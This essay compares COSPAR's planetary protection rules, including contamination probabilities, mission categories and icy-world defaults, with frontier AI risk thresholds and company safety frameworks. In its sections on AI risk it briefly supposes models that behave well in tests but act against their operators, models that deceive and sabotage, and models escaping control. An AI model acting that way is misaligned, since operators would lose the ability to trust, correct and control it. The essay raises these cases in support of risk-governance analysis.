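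Industry has too much influence in AI, whereas it had too little in planetary protection. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It has published technical reports on capability evaluations, thresholds and safeguards, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Its members know how the models work, and a standard written without them would probably contain tests that nobody can run. But the Forum has no counterpart to the Panel's nine scientists, and its members would bear the cost of any limit it proposed.

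An AI panel could sensibly borrow COSPAR's rule about its chair. It could give companies seats but reserve the chair and a majority of the votes for people who neither work for a developer nor represent a government trying to attract one.

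## Setting a tolerable probability

In October 1959 Abe Silverstein, NASA's director of space flight programs, ordered that payloads which might hit another world "must be sterilized before launching". Read strictly, this meant killing or removing every microbe aboard. Engineers could not do this, as Meltzer recounts in *When Biospheres Collide* (2011). Treatment harsh enough to kill everything could also ruin the equipment, and even hospital sterilisation leaves some organisms alive. NASA gave up on complete sterility and therefore had to set a tolerable probability of contamination above zero.

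The first candidate came from L. D. Jaffe, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He estimated that the best sterilisation methods of the day could reduce the chance of a surviving microbe to 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and a NASA conference in July 1962 adopted that figure as a goal. Jaffe assumed that an Earth microbe released on Mars would almost certainly grow. For Venus, he put the chance of suitable conditions at 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). He therefore divided 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻³ and recommended that the chance of releasing live organisms into its upper atmosphere be limited to 1 in 10.

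An AI company could set a limit in the same way, by measuring how often its best safeguards fail and calling that rate tolerable. Engineers could meet such a limit, but if the safeguards are poor, the limit will be too, because it doesn't take into account how much harm a failure would do.

### Sagan and Coleman's argument

COSPAR adopted its first numerical limits after a meeting in Florence in May 1964. The chance that a spacecraft meant to land on a planet or enter its atmosphere carried a single viable organism had to be below 1 in 10,000. The chance that an unsterilised flyby or orbiter would hit the planet by accident could be at most 3 in 100,000. *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981) points out that COSPAR accepted these figures only as "tentatively recommended interim objectives".

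The reasoning behind the probability limits came from the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman, who asked how clean each spacecraft had to be for biologists to finish their work on Mars before one contaminated the planet. They assumed the work would take 1,200 successful experiments and wanted a 99.9 per cent probability that Mars would still be uncontaminated at the end. In *Contamination of Mars*, Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967) describe the 99.9 per cent figure, which was not derived from data, as a measure of "our commitment to this goal".

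A 99.9 per cent chance of success leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, and Sagan and Coleman gave half of that to landers and half to flybys and orbiters. With 20 experiments on each lander, 1,200 experiments need 60 landers. They estimated a 1 in 100 chance that a microbe on the surface would multiply and spread. If everything worked, each lander could therefore have about an 8 in 10,000 chance of depositing one live microbe, since 60 × 0.01 × 0.0008 is about half of 1 in 1,000. The 30 flybys and orbiters they expected would share the other half, at about 2 in 100,000 each.

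But Sagan and Coleman assumed that only about one experiment in ten would work and find the conditions it was designed for, and that one lander in ten would fail after touchdown. On those assumptions, 1,200 successful experiments would take about 670 landers. *A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, which grew out of comments to a NASA subcommittee in December 1965, objected that nobody would launch nearly that many in a decade. It worked backwards from COSPAR's limits and found that they suited a programme of about 555 landers. For a more plausible 30, COSPAR could have met the same overall target while allowing a chance of about 2 in 1,000 of an organism aboard a lander, some twenty times its actual limit. The paper also redid Sagan and Coleman's calculation with their own inputs, got stricter limits than they had published, and traced most of the difference to logarithms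 taken to the wrong base.

Eight of the nine members of COSPAR's study group were in Florence (the Soviet member was ill), and each gave a best estimate of every quantity in the equation rather than simply copying Sagan and Coleman's values. They then discussed the results until they settled on a limit. For landers, it was 10⁻⁴, which Jaffe had already named as the best that sterilisation could achieve. The match may be a coincidence, but a calculation with so many adjustable inputs can hardly count as independent support for the figure.

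Steg and Cornell suggested in *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars* that the requirements might be too strict. Their model included a second kind of loss, the data that scientists fail to collect. The same objection applies to a tolerable probability for AI, because a model that a company holds back helps nobody, though the people who would have benefited may not be the ones it would have harmed.

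### One chance in a thousand, shared out

The 1964 limit for landers applied to what a spacecraft carried. By 1969 COSPAR had instead agreed to limit the chance of contaminating a planet to 1 in 1,000 over the whole period of biological exploration. According to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, that period at one point meant the twenty years from 1968 to 1988.

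Engineers could not work out how clean one spacecraft had to be from a total for a whole planet, so COSPAR divided the total. The United States and the Soviet Union each received 4.4 in 10,000, and all other countries shared the remaining 1.2 in 10,000. NASA's planetary quarantine officer then divided the American share among missions. The two Viking missions, which NASA launched to Mars in 1975, were first allocated 7.2 in 100,000 each. Meltzer reports that after several Mariner probes had reached Mars without mishap, the officer raised this to 2 in 10,000 for the pair, which was about 45 per cent of the American share for Mars.

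The scheme depended on a forecast of the number of missions. A 1967 study forecast 64 flights towards Mars by 2000. If the forecast was too high, each mission had to be cleaner than necessary, and if it was too low, the allowance would run out. By 1981 NASA had put off further exploration of Mars until the 1990s, and Barengoltz and colleagues listed the dependence on forecasts among the method's inherent weaknesses.

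COSPAR's 1969 target specifies an event, a period and a numerical probability. AI rules tend to specify the event but not a numerical probability. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, but it describes the likelihood only as foreseeable and material. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies are expected to estimate the probability of harm as well as its severity, but they can express the estimate as a word such as "moderate".

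Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed something closer to COSPAR's approach in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A threshold of this kind might be that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They accept that nobody can yet estimate such likelihoods reliably, so they recommend that companies set a risk threshold, use it to work out a capability threshold, and make most decisions by the capability threshold. They also think regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk is too much. COSPAR likewise derived a cleanliness standard from a tolerable chance of contamination, and its experience suggests that the derivation is the weak point.

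### The contamination formula

To show that a mission stayed within its allocation, engineers multiplied a count of microbes by a chain of probabilities. Writers group the factors in different ways. In the version that the National Academies describe, the probability of contamination is:

Pc = N₀ × R × PS × PI × PR × Pg

| Factor | Meaning | Basis for an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| N₀ | number of organisms on the spacecraft before cleaning | samples and cultures |
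| R | fraction that remains after cleaning or sterilisation | laboratory kill rates |
| PS | chance that an organism survives the flight and entry | tests in simulated space |
| PI | chance that the spacecraft hits the surface (close to 1 for a planned landing) | flight and crash records |
| PR | chance that an organism gets out of the spacecraft | fracture and erosion tests |
| Pg | chance that a released organism multiplies there | expert judgement |

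NASA and its contractors worked to estimate most of these. *Planetary Quarantine*, a survey by Hall, the NASA official who ran the programme, describes experiments at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory that kept microbes in simulated space conditions for up to 180 days. To estimate release, Boeing smashed contaminated pellets of spacecraft material at high speed and sandblasted others. No comparable test existed for growth on Mars. Laboratories could imitate the cold and the thin air, but Hall calls their results inconclusive because nobody knew how much water a microbe would find there.

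A Viking lander could have up to 300,000 spores left after cleaning, before its final sterilisation. If, for illustration, survival, impact and release together have a probability of 0.01, then 3,000 of those spores reach the Martian environment alive, and the estimated probability of contamination is 3,000 times the probability of growth. Heating the whole lander, as NASA did with Viking, cuts the 300,000 spores to 30.

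| Probability of growth | Result with 300,000 spores | Result with 30 spores |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻² | 30 | 3 × 10⁻³ |

Each Viking launch was allowed a 10⁻⁴ probability of contaminating Mars. The same unheated lander passes easily if the probability of growth is 10⁻¹⁰ and fails if it is 10⁻⁷. A single 1978 report gave both values, the first for most of the Martian surface and the second for the polar caps.

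The bottom row uses Sagan and Coleman's growth probability of 1 in 100. For the unheated lander, the formula gives 30. This is the expected number of organisms that would take hold, which approximates a probability only when it is far below 1. Even the heated lander fails in this row. Anyone who believed that value had to worry about single organisms, as COSPAR did in 1964.

### Disagreement over the growth probability

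Although the true growth probability presumably stayed the same between 1964 and 1978, published estimates of it differed by as much as ten orders of magnitude over that period, according to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006).

In 1967 the biologist Norman Horowitz and two colleagues argued in *Science* that COSPAR should relax its standard, because microbes inside a spacecraft would almost never get out and any that did would almost never grow. Sagan and colleagues replied that the relevant probabilities were uncertain by factors of 100 or more. Mars might have briny pools, warm spots or a film of water each morning, and future landers would head for such places. They calculated that one microbe dividing once a month, with nothing to limit it, would within a decade fill the Martian soil as densely as microbes fill the Earth's. They offered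 this only as an illustration, but it explains why they refused to treat a very small risk as zero. They wanted the burden of proof to fall on whoever proposed to relax the standard when experts disagreed.

A burden of proof decides the outcome when the evidence is evenly balanced, but an engineer still needs a value for the formula. In 1970 the Space Science Board, which advised NASA, gave a best estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁹, with less than one chance in a thousand that the true figure exceeded 10⁻⁴. NASA adopted 10⁻⁶ for Viking, which was several hundred times higher than the best estimate, and so more cautious, but well below the upper bound. At that value NASA had to heat-sterilise the whole lander, though not the orbiter. It is unclear exactly what the board advised, since Hall reports its recommended value that year as 10⁻⁴.

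The 1970 estimate at least separated the scientists' job of supplying a range from NASA's job of choosing how cautious to be within it. AI standards could do the same by specifying which value in an expert panel's range to use, such as the one the panel thinks has only a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded. Without such a rule, a company can pick the middle of the range and a critic the top, and both can claim to be following the science.

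Viking found strong oxidants in the Martian soil and no detectable organic compounds, so NASA asked for new values. The National Research Council's *Recommendations on Quarantine Policy for Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, Neptune, and Titan* (1978) supplied them "reluctantly". Its committee thought the chance of a habitable spot on Mars "extremely low" but knew of no quantitative basis for turning those words into a number. It produced one anyway, because COSPAR's policy required it. For the top 6 centimetres of soil away from the poles, the committee multiplied six guesses:

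| Condition for growth | Committee's value |
|---|---|
| enough liquid water | below 10⁻² |
| surviving repeated freezing and thawing | below 10⁻¹ |
| avoiding lethal ultraviolet light | below 10⁻¹ |
| the right organic compounds | far below 10⁻² |
| no powerful oxidants | far below 10⁻³ |
| an organism that can live without oxygen | 10⁻¹ |

The product is 10⁻¹⁰. Multiplying the six factors treats them as independent, but the committee's findings suggest they are not. The committee took the lack of organic compounds as evidence of how powerful the oxidants were, so a place without oxidants would be more likely to contain organic compounds. If organic compounds were certain to be present wherever oxidants were absent, the product would rise to 10⁻⁸. Water and shelter from ultraviolet light might well occur in the same places too.

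The committee assigned 10⁻⁸ to deeper soil and 10⁻⁷ to the polar caps without giving such a breakdown. It considered both too cold for any known Earth organism. The caps got the higher value because scientists knew less about them and the committee wanted to treat them "with prudence". The thousandfold difference between the surface and the caps, which decides whether the unheated lander passes in the example, therefore partly reflects a lack of knowledge about the caps.

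The committee disliked assigning these probabilities as much as its critics did. Barengoltz and colleagues quote its view that "the assignment of numerical probabilities to phenomena that are qualitatively unknown is inappropriate". They add that the growth probability was the least certain factor in the formula yet dominated the result, and that scientists kept supplying values mainly as a concession to engineers. Even so, under the 1978 values, a normal landing away from the poles no longer needed heat sterilisation.

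Harold Klein convened a workshop to review the 1978 values. Klein (1993), *Planetary protection issues for the MESUR mission*, reports that participants agreed almost unanimously that the values were either right or still too high. But a sample calculation in the National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report* (1992) showed that, with a growth probability of 10⁻¹⁰, a spacecraft could carry about 10¹¹ organisms, or 100,000 on every square centimetre, and still meet COSPAR's target of 1 in 1,000. The *Assessment* called for landers at least as clean as Viking had been before sterilisation, so it concluded that planners should abandon the method. COSPAR had already replaced it in 1984 with categories based on target and type of mission.

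Even without the formula, anyone who sets a spore limit and believes it keeps the risk tolerable is assuming something about the probability of growth, as the National Academies observed in 2006. In the example, a limit of 300,000 spores is consistent with a 10⁻⁴ target only if the growth probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. An AI capability threshold contains the same sort of hidden estimate. A company that lets a model help with one step in making a pathogen but not the next has made an assumption about how likely people are to complete the remaining steps, whether or not it writes that assumption down.

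### The unmeasurable factor in AI

AI risk models now look much like the contamination formula. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* together with nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks. The models split an attack into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. Experts, and language models imitating experts, judge how a score on a test of hacking skills translates into each quantity. A simulation then combines their estimates and carries the uncertainty through to the result, which was not possible with the single values in the 1978 report.

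Several factors have rough counterparts in AI. People who want to misuse a model are like the organisms on a spacecraft, and safeguards are like sterilisation, since both reduce a starting number by a fraction that testers can measure. The growth probability corresponds to the chance that a model's help leads to actual harm. For a biological weapon, this is the chance that someone with the model's advice goes on to make and release a working pathogen. For loss of control, it is the chance that a model which behaves well in tests acts against its operators when it has a real opportunity. A capability evaluation provides some evidence about these probabilities but doesn't settle them, just as testing bacteria in a chilled laboratory dish provides only some evidence about whether they would grow on Mars.

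In an invented example, 1,000 people a year try to get a model's help to start an epidemic, and safeguards stop 99 per cent of them, so ten get help. If each of the ten has one chance in a million of succeeding, the expected number of epidemics is 10⁻⁵ a year, which is below a limit of 10⁻⁴. If each has one chance in 10,000, the expected number is 10⁻³, which is above the limit. More testing of the safeguards or a more exact count of the people who ask would not show which chance of success is closer to the truth.

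Quantitative limits suit cyber attacks better than engineered pandemics. Cyber attacks happen constantly, and victims, insurers and police keep records of them, so a modeller who predicts a rise in successful attacks can check the prediction within a year or so. Nobody has comparable records of engineered pandemics. A standard could reasonably require a numerical estimate for cyber crime but a range and the reasoning behind it for biological weapons, since estimates for biological weapons are less reliable.

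Probability estimates are harder to keep current for AI than for Mars. The Martian surface stayed much the same while scientists learned about it, and a panel in Klein's workshop could endorse values that were more than a decade old. The chance that an AI model's help leads to harm can change with the next model, or when somebody connects the same model to better tools, so an estimate for AI needs an expiry date.

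It also matters who makes the estimate. COSPAR still uses a probability for icy moons, requiring that the chance of accidentally contaminating an ocean be at most 10⁻⁴. *Enabling Mars Exploration Through a Risk Informed Decision Framework* (Benardini, Lalime and Spry, 2026) describes how NASA divides the work. The project estimates what it can control, such as reliability, trajectory and cleaning, while NASA's scientists assess what would happen to microbes after they arrived. An AI standard could divide the work the same way. The developer would estimate how often its safeguards fail, and specialists in pathogens or crime who do not work for the developer would estimate what follows. Otherwise the developer would also supply the second estimate, which can decide the result and is the hardest for outsiders to check.

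### Adding up missions and models

Limiting the risk from each mission does not limit the total risk. If each mission has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars and the chances are independent, 100 missions have a combined chance of about 1 per cent. That is ten times COSPAR's 1969 target for the whole period, even though every mission would have met its own limit. The target could be met only because COSPAR and NASA also divided it into shares.

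If each mission has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars, the combined risk from 100 missions is at most 1 per cent. It may be lower, because the risks are probably not independent. The probability that Earth microbes would grow depends largely on conditions on Mars. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that Mars has places where Earth microbes thrive, and any lander would contaminate those places if they exist, then the risk is 1 in 10,000 for one mission and also for all 100 together, because the first would already have done the damage. If the danger comes instead from accidents that happen separately to each spacecraft, such as a failed engine burn, the total risk grows with each launch.

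The AI commitments mostly apply to one company or one model at a time. If 20 companies each released five models a year, and each model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk could reach 1 per cent a year. Here too the risks may overlap. A criminal who uses one company's model may not use another's, so a second model with the same abilities could add little risk. But if every company relies on the same evaluation and it misses a dangerous ability, they will all underestimate the risk from their models.

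Choosing the unit to which the limit applies is also difficult. A mission to Mars is easy to count, whereas an AI model may go through many versions and run as millions of copies for years. A limit per model would let a company serve ten times as many people with no change in the permitted risk, and would give it a reason to call a new system an update. Aviation regulators avoid this by tying the limit to use, allowing about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, although the total still rises with traffic. An annual limit covering all the AI models a company has in service would be harder to evade than a limit per model.

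A cap on the whole industry would need someone to hand out shares, as COSPAR did. Two countries took 88 per cent of its allowance, and the rest of the world accepted what was left, perhaps because few others had any plans to go to Mars. Governments seem unlikely to accept a similar division for AI, because a share of the tolerable risk would in effect be a licence to compete, and the present leaders would get the largest shares. Even without shares, a regulator could estimate the industry's total risk each year and tighten the limit for every company when the total rises too far.

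Any limit on total probability also raises the question of how to respond to someone else's carelessness. In 1967 Bruce Murray and two colleagues argued that the Soviet probe Zond 2 might already have hit Mars, and that the United States could therefore relax its own standard considerably. Sagan and colleagues compared this to seeing a man throw a lighted match into a dry forest and deciding that it is safe to throw more, when a later match could start a fire even if the first went out. They accepted that keeping Mars clean was worth somewhat less effort if it was probably contaminated already.

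OpenAI reserved a similar option in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. The case for adjusting them is strongest when the rival's model already gives criminals everything they could get from OpenAI's. It is much weaker when the danger is a model escaping control, because each additional model adds to the chance that one will escape.

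## Sorting cases into categories

By 1978 NASA's planners depended on a formula whose most important factor, the growth probability, was a guess that the people responsible for it disliked making. NASA then looked for a simpler policy with less mathematics, and proposed one to COSPAR in 1982. Donald DeVincenzi and others published the proposal in 1983, and COSPAR adopted it in 1984. Planners would now assign each mission to a category based on its target and what it would do there, and each category had its own precautions.

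### Why COSPAR gave up the calculation

In 1990 NASA was planning new Mars landers and asked the National Research Council for updated advice on avoiding contamination of the planet. In its 1992 report, quoted in the National Academies' later history of the policy, the council supported the categories as a "significant step forward". It found that the probabilistic approach had created "considerable uncertainty", a concern raised by virtually every group that had studied the problem. The council thought that estimating the potential for contaminating Mars was "difficult, if not impossible".

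The report also described the growth probability on Mars as "so small as to be of no consequence". Scientists can be confident that a quantity is too small to matter even if they can't put a value on it. The council concluded that landers no longer needed severe sterilisation just to stop microbes from spreading, but still needed cleaning to protect later searches for life. It therefore recommended stricter treatment for landers carrying instruments to look for living organisms, and COSPAR made this distinction part of its categories.

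The policy still depends on judgements of probability. Category II covers targets where scientists see only a "remote" chance of contamination that would compromise future research, and Categories III and IV cover targets where the chance is "significant". COSPAR defines both words without numbers. "Remote" means that a target has no places where Earth organisms could survive and replicate, or that those organisms are very unlikely to reach them. "Significant" means that such places exist and that a plausible mechanism could carry contamination to them. A panel judges the likelihood of contamination once for each kind of target, and that judgement then applies to individual missions.

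Sorting missions into categories loses some precision, since two landers in the same category face the same rules even if one is far more likely to break up on landing. COSPAR reduces this problem by requiring a contamination analysis from the riskier missions.

For AI, changing who makes the judgement may matter more than simplifying it. A developer that estimates the probability of harm separately for each of its models has a commercial reason to prefer low estimates. If an outside panel has already fixed the categories, the developer can only argue about which one its model belongs in. It probably will, but outsiders can follow that argument more easily than a dispute over one of several factors in a formula.

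### The five categories

COSPAR ranks targets by how much scientists could learn from them about the origin of life and by how easily a spacecraft could spoil the evidence. The table lists the main entries in the 2026 policy, with a past mission that fits each one.

| Category | Targets and missions | Main requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | any one-way mission to Mercury, Jupiter's moon Io or heat-altered asteroids | little or nothing | MESSENGER, which crashed into Mercury in 2015 |
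| II | any one-way mission to Venus, the Moon, comets, the giant planets or carbon-rich asteroids | a short plan, and reports on where the spacecraft ends up | Rosetta, which put a lander on a comet in 2014 |
| III | flybys and orbiters of Mars and, by default, of icy worlds | clean assembly and a limit on accidental contamination | Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter |
| IV | landers on Mars and, by default, on icy worlds | microbe counts, a contamination analysis and sometimes sterilisation | Phoenix, which dug into Martian ice in 2008 |
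| V | all missions that bring samples back | the rules for the outbound flight, plus containment if the return is "restricted" | OSIRIS-REx, which delivered pieces of the asteroid Bennu in 2023 |

The type of mission changes the category only where the target is sensitive. At Mars, an orbiter is in Category III and a lander is in Category IV, whereas Rosetta's orbiter and lander are both in Category II.

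A mission's main target doesn't determine all of its requirements. Planners of a probe that swings past Mars on its way to Jupiter have to consider the chance of it hitting Mars, and for any mission the chance of a discarded rocket stage hitting Mars must be at most 1 in 10,000 over 50 years. The policy is also inconsistent about Category I, the lowest category. One of its tables lists documentation among the guidelines for that category, and another lists none.

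The operator of a Mars orbiter must either show that the craft's chance of hitting the planet is at most 1 per cent in the first 20 years after launch and at most 5 per cent in the next 30, or make the craft as clean as a basic lander. An operator who wants a low orbit, which decays sooner, can therefore use one by cleaning the orbiter more thoroughly.

COSPAR divides Category IV for Mars into three subcategories. IVa covers ordinary landers, IVb covers landers that look for living organisms, and IVc, which COSPAR added in 2002, covers missions to special regions. These are the parts of Mars where Earth organisms might multiply or Martian life might exist. IVb and IVc have much stricter spore limits than IVa, but a mission may apply those limits to only the parts that touch the sample or the special region, if it can keep those parts clean. For Phoenix, NASA sterilised the digging arm rather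 than the whole lander, and sealed the arm in a protective bag.

A mission that returns to Earth is placed in Category V in addition to its outbound category. If the return is restricted, the spacecraft must not crash on the Earth or the Moon, and any unsterilised material must stay contained. The Moon is included so that people can travel between it and the Earth without quarantine. Returns from Mars are always restricted, while returns from the Moon and Venus never are.

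The nearest AI equivalents of target and mission type are what a model can do and what people use it for. Most companies' safety frameworks sort models by ability alone, but one threshold in Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines the two. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act alone and deceive people well enough to make serious sabotage plausible. The same model might be below that threshold when used as a homework tutor and above it when used to help train its successor.

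Sorting by use is riskier for AI, however, because an AI system's use can change after release. An orbiter can't become a lander after launch, but a customer can give a chatbot access to a company's servers in an afternoon. A use-based category would work only while the developer controls access to the model, and the developer loses that control once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

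### Six questions about a sample

COSPAR can't list every asteroid and comet that a mission might sample. For small bodies and icy worlds it uses a test from a 1998 National Research Council report, which asks whether the "preponderance of scientific evidence" indicates that:

1. there was never liquid water in or on the body;
2. it never had an energy source that living things could use;
3. it never had enough organic matter, or the ingredients for it, to support life;
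4. it was heated above 160°C after its liquid water disappeared;
5. it has received enough radiation to sterilise life of the kind found on Earth;
6. equivalent material already reaches the Earth naturally, for example in meteorites.

Containment is necessary only if the answer to all six questions is "no" or "uncertain". A "yes" to any of the first five should mean that nothing on the body is alive, and a "yes" to the sixth means that Earth has already been exposed to such material. The test can be lenient. For example, the asteroid Bennu's rocks contain organic matter and minerals that formed in water, so the answers to the first and third questions are "no". But meteorites of similar material fall to Earth, so the answer to the sixth is "yes", and OSIRIS-REx brought its sample home without containment.

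Phobos, the larger of Mars's two moons, is harder to categorize. The Japanese space agency, JAXA, plans to bring back a sample on a mission it originally meant to launch in 2024. Few scientists expect Phobos to have life of its own. But meteorites that strike Mars throw rock into space, and some of it lands on Phobos, possibly with Martian microbes inside.

Scientists disagree about whether Phobos is a captured asteroid or debris from a collision, so the first four answers are plausibly "uncertain". The answer about radiation depends on where the spacecraft digs. Fujita, Kurosawa and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Assessment of the probability of microbial contamination for sample return* that radiation sterilises exposed ground over thousands of years, but takes millions where later impacts have buried the Martian debris. The last answer seems to be "yes", because rocks from Mars land on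 Earth, though a meteorite that drifted through space for millions of years is arguably not "equivalent" to a rock that reached Phobos soon after a recent impact.

The test also works badly when the danger may have come from elsewhere, because the first four questions concern a body's own history. If geologists proved that Phobos had never had liquid water, the answer to the first question would become "yes" and the policy, read literally, would no longer require containment, even though the discovery would have no bearing on microbes that had come from Mars.

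JAXA's researchers instead calculated the probability that the sample contains an unsterilised particle 10 nanometres or more across, which had to be less than one in a million. An earlier study for the European Space Agency had found that a mission to the Martian moons could well exceed this limit. It assumed that Martian debris had settled evenly over the moons and that every microbe survived being blasted off Mars. Fujita and colleagues included the microbes killed by the impact and by heating in the Martian atmosphere. They found that most fragments smaller than 3 centimetres either fail to reach Phobos or arrive sterilised. In the second part of the study, Kurosawa, Genda and colleagues (2019) examined what happens to the surviving microbes on the moons.

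According to the review *Mars* (2021), the combined result was that the mission could stay within the limit if it took less than 100 grams from the top few tens of centimetres. COSPAR classified the return as unrestricted but, according to the same review, strongly recommended a new assessment before the samples come back.

The calculation starts from the number of microbes in Martian soil. Nobody has found any there, so Fujita and colleagues assumed between a million and a billion cells per kilogram, by analogy with the Atacama Desert and Antarctica. The final probability is directly proportional to this number, and they acknowledge that the baseline is "of political nature rather than of scientific". The six questions have the advantage of not requiring such a number.

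The sixth question resembles the argument that one more AI model adds little danger if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model. But meteorites have been falling for billions of years, and life on Earth has survived whatever they carried. A rival's model may have been available for only three months, which is too short to show that it is harmless. An AI version of this question would need to specify how long the equivalent help must have been available and what evidence there is that it did no harm.

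### The default for icy worlds

The 2026 policy is stricter about spacecraft bound for icy worlds, which it defines as nearly round bodies whose outer layer is mostly water ice. COSPAR lists 27 known or suspected examples, including Europa, Titan and Pluto. Many have, or may have, liquid water under the ice. The previous policy put only Europa and Enceladus in Category III. Some others were in a provisional version of Category II, with special conditions that COSPAR admits were often thought unclear and hard to apply.

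Every icy world now starts in a strict category, III for a flyby or orbiter and IV for a lander. To move down to Category II, a mission must show a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 that any part of the spacecraft will reach a place warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years. COSPAR chose that temperature because no known Earth organism can replicate below it. The old criterion was liquid water, but some brines stay liquid below −40°C and are too salty for anything to live in.

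The analysis has to cover the chance of hitting the target or another sensitive moon nearby, the worst plausible angle and speed of impact, and how debris could sink through the ice. One of the policy's examples is JUICE, a European spacecraft on its way to Jupiter's moon Ganymede. Olivier Grasset and others calculated in 2013 that debris from a crash would take at least 7,000 years to reach warm enough ice, seven times COSPAR's protection period. The same case would be hard to make for a mission to Europa or Enceladus, where there may be water close to the surface.

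Cleaning the spacecraft doesn't help a mission qualify for Category II, because the test counts any component, sterile or not. Cleaning matters only for a mission that stays in Category III, which must show that the chance of a living organism reaching a warm place is below 1 in 10,000. Suppose a Europa orbiter has a 1 in 100 chance of putting debris into warm ice. It can't qualify for Category II, but it can meet the Category III limit if the chance of a live microbe arriving with that debris is below 1 in 100.

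This test brings a probability back into the choice of category, 42 years after COSPAR dropped probabilities as the basis of its policy. Unlike the earlier policy, the test doesn't require the mission to estimate whether microbes would grow in the warm ice, because COSPAR assumes that they might. The estimate rests mostly on orbital mechanics and the physics of ice, which engineers and geologists can check against observations.

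### Who has to prove what

In both tests, the burden of proof is on the people who want the lighter rules. If scientists know nothing about an asteroid, all six answers are "uncertain" and the sample must be contained, and a mission to an icy moon likewise stays in the strict category if they know nothing about the moon's interior. But the two tests require different amounts of proof. A spacecraft going to an icy world has to get below one specified probability, while a returning sample can pass on any one of the six questions with only a preponderance of the evidence, which in a court would mean "more likely than not".

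A low standard of proof can give odd results when any one of six reasons can exempt a sample from containment. Suppose scientists are 51 per cent sure that radiation has sterilised one asteroid, and certain that none of the other five reasons applies. A sample from it is unrestricted, despite a 49 per cent chance that no reason for exempting it is valid. For another asteroid, they give each of the six reasons a 40 per cent chance of being valid. If the reasons are independent, the chance that none is valid is only about 5 per cent (0.6⁶), yet this sample must be contained because no single reason is likely enough.

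It is also odd that the looser standard applies to bringing material to Earth, which COSPAR considers the more serious danger. One defence is that a typical asteroid is already very unlikely to have life, so even a modest further reason for thinking it sterile leaves little risk. That defence is weaker for Europa. COSPAR's glossary lists Europa and Enceladus among the bodies with restricted returns, but its tables apply the six questions to samples from all icy worlds. Radiation at Europa's surface is intense, so a mission that collected only surface ice might claim a "yes" to the fifth question.

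The icy-worlds rule suits AI better because the developer knows more about its model than anyone else and has a stake in how it is categorized. A strict default gives the developer a reason to produce evidence. If a model stays in the light category until a regulator proves that it is dangerous, the developer is better off not looking for dangers. The rule would still need a lighter category that a harmless model can reach, or developers would have no reason to do the analysis.

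### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act already sets a default of this kind by presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The provider can argue that its model's particular characteristics make it an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using other criteria such as the number of users. Like roundness and ice in COSPAR's rule, the amount of computation isn't dangerous in itself but is easier to establish than the danger. Unlike COSPAR, the Act doesn't specify how small the risk must be for a model to qualify as an exception.

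Governments have set different thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore presumed risky under EU law but is not a frontier model under California law. A US executive order of October 2023 also set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

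A compute threshold, unlike an icy moon's category, goes out of date as algorithms improve. In its framework, Anthropic illustrates a normal rate of progress with a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in the efficiency of algorithms. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match the capability of a model trained with 10²⁵ operations by using about 3 × 10²⁴ a year later, or about 10²⁴ two years later, and the new model would escape the presumption. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the lower threshold would then cover a growing number of small developers, many of whose models pose no unusual risk.

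### Capability tiers

Companies sort their models by testing what they can do. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a "High" tier for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" tier for those that could create new ones. High-tier models need safeguards before release, and Critical-tier models need them during development too.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used numbered safety levels, and a model could remain at level 2 if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for level 3. This became harder to show as models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but it conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It had already promised to write a report on the risk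 of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic adopted this strict default, much like COSPAR's for icy worlds, because it could no longer tell with confidence whether its models had crossed the threshold.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its framework and stopped building its recommendations around safety levels. It kept capability thresholds, but at each one it recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic explains that it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough.

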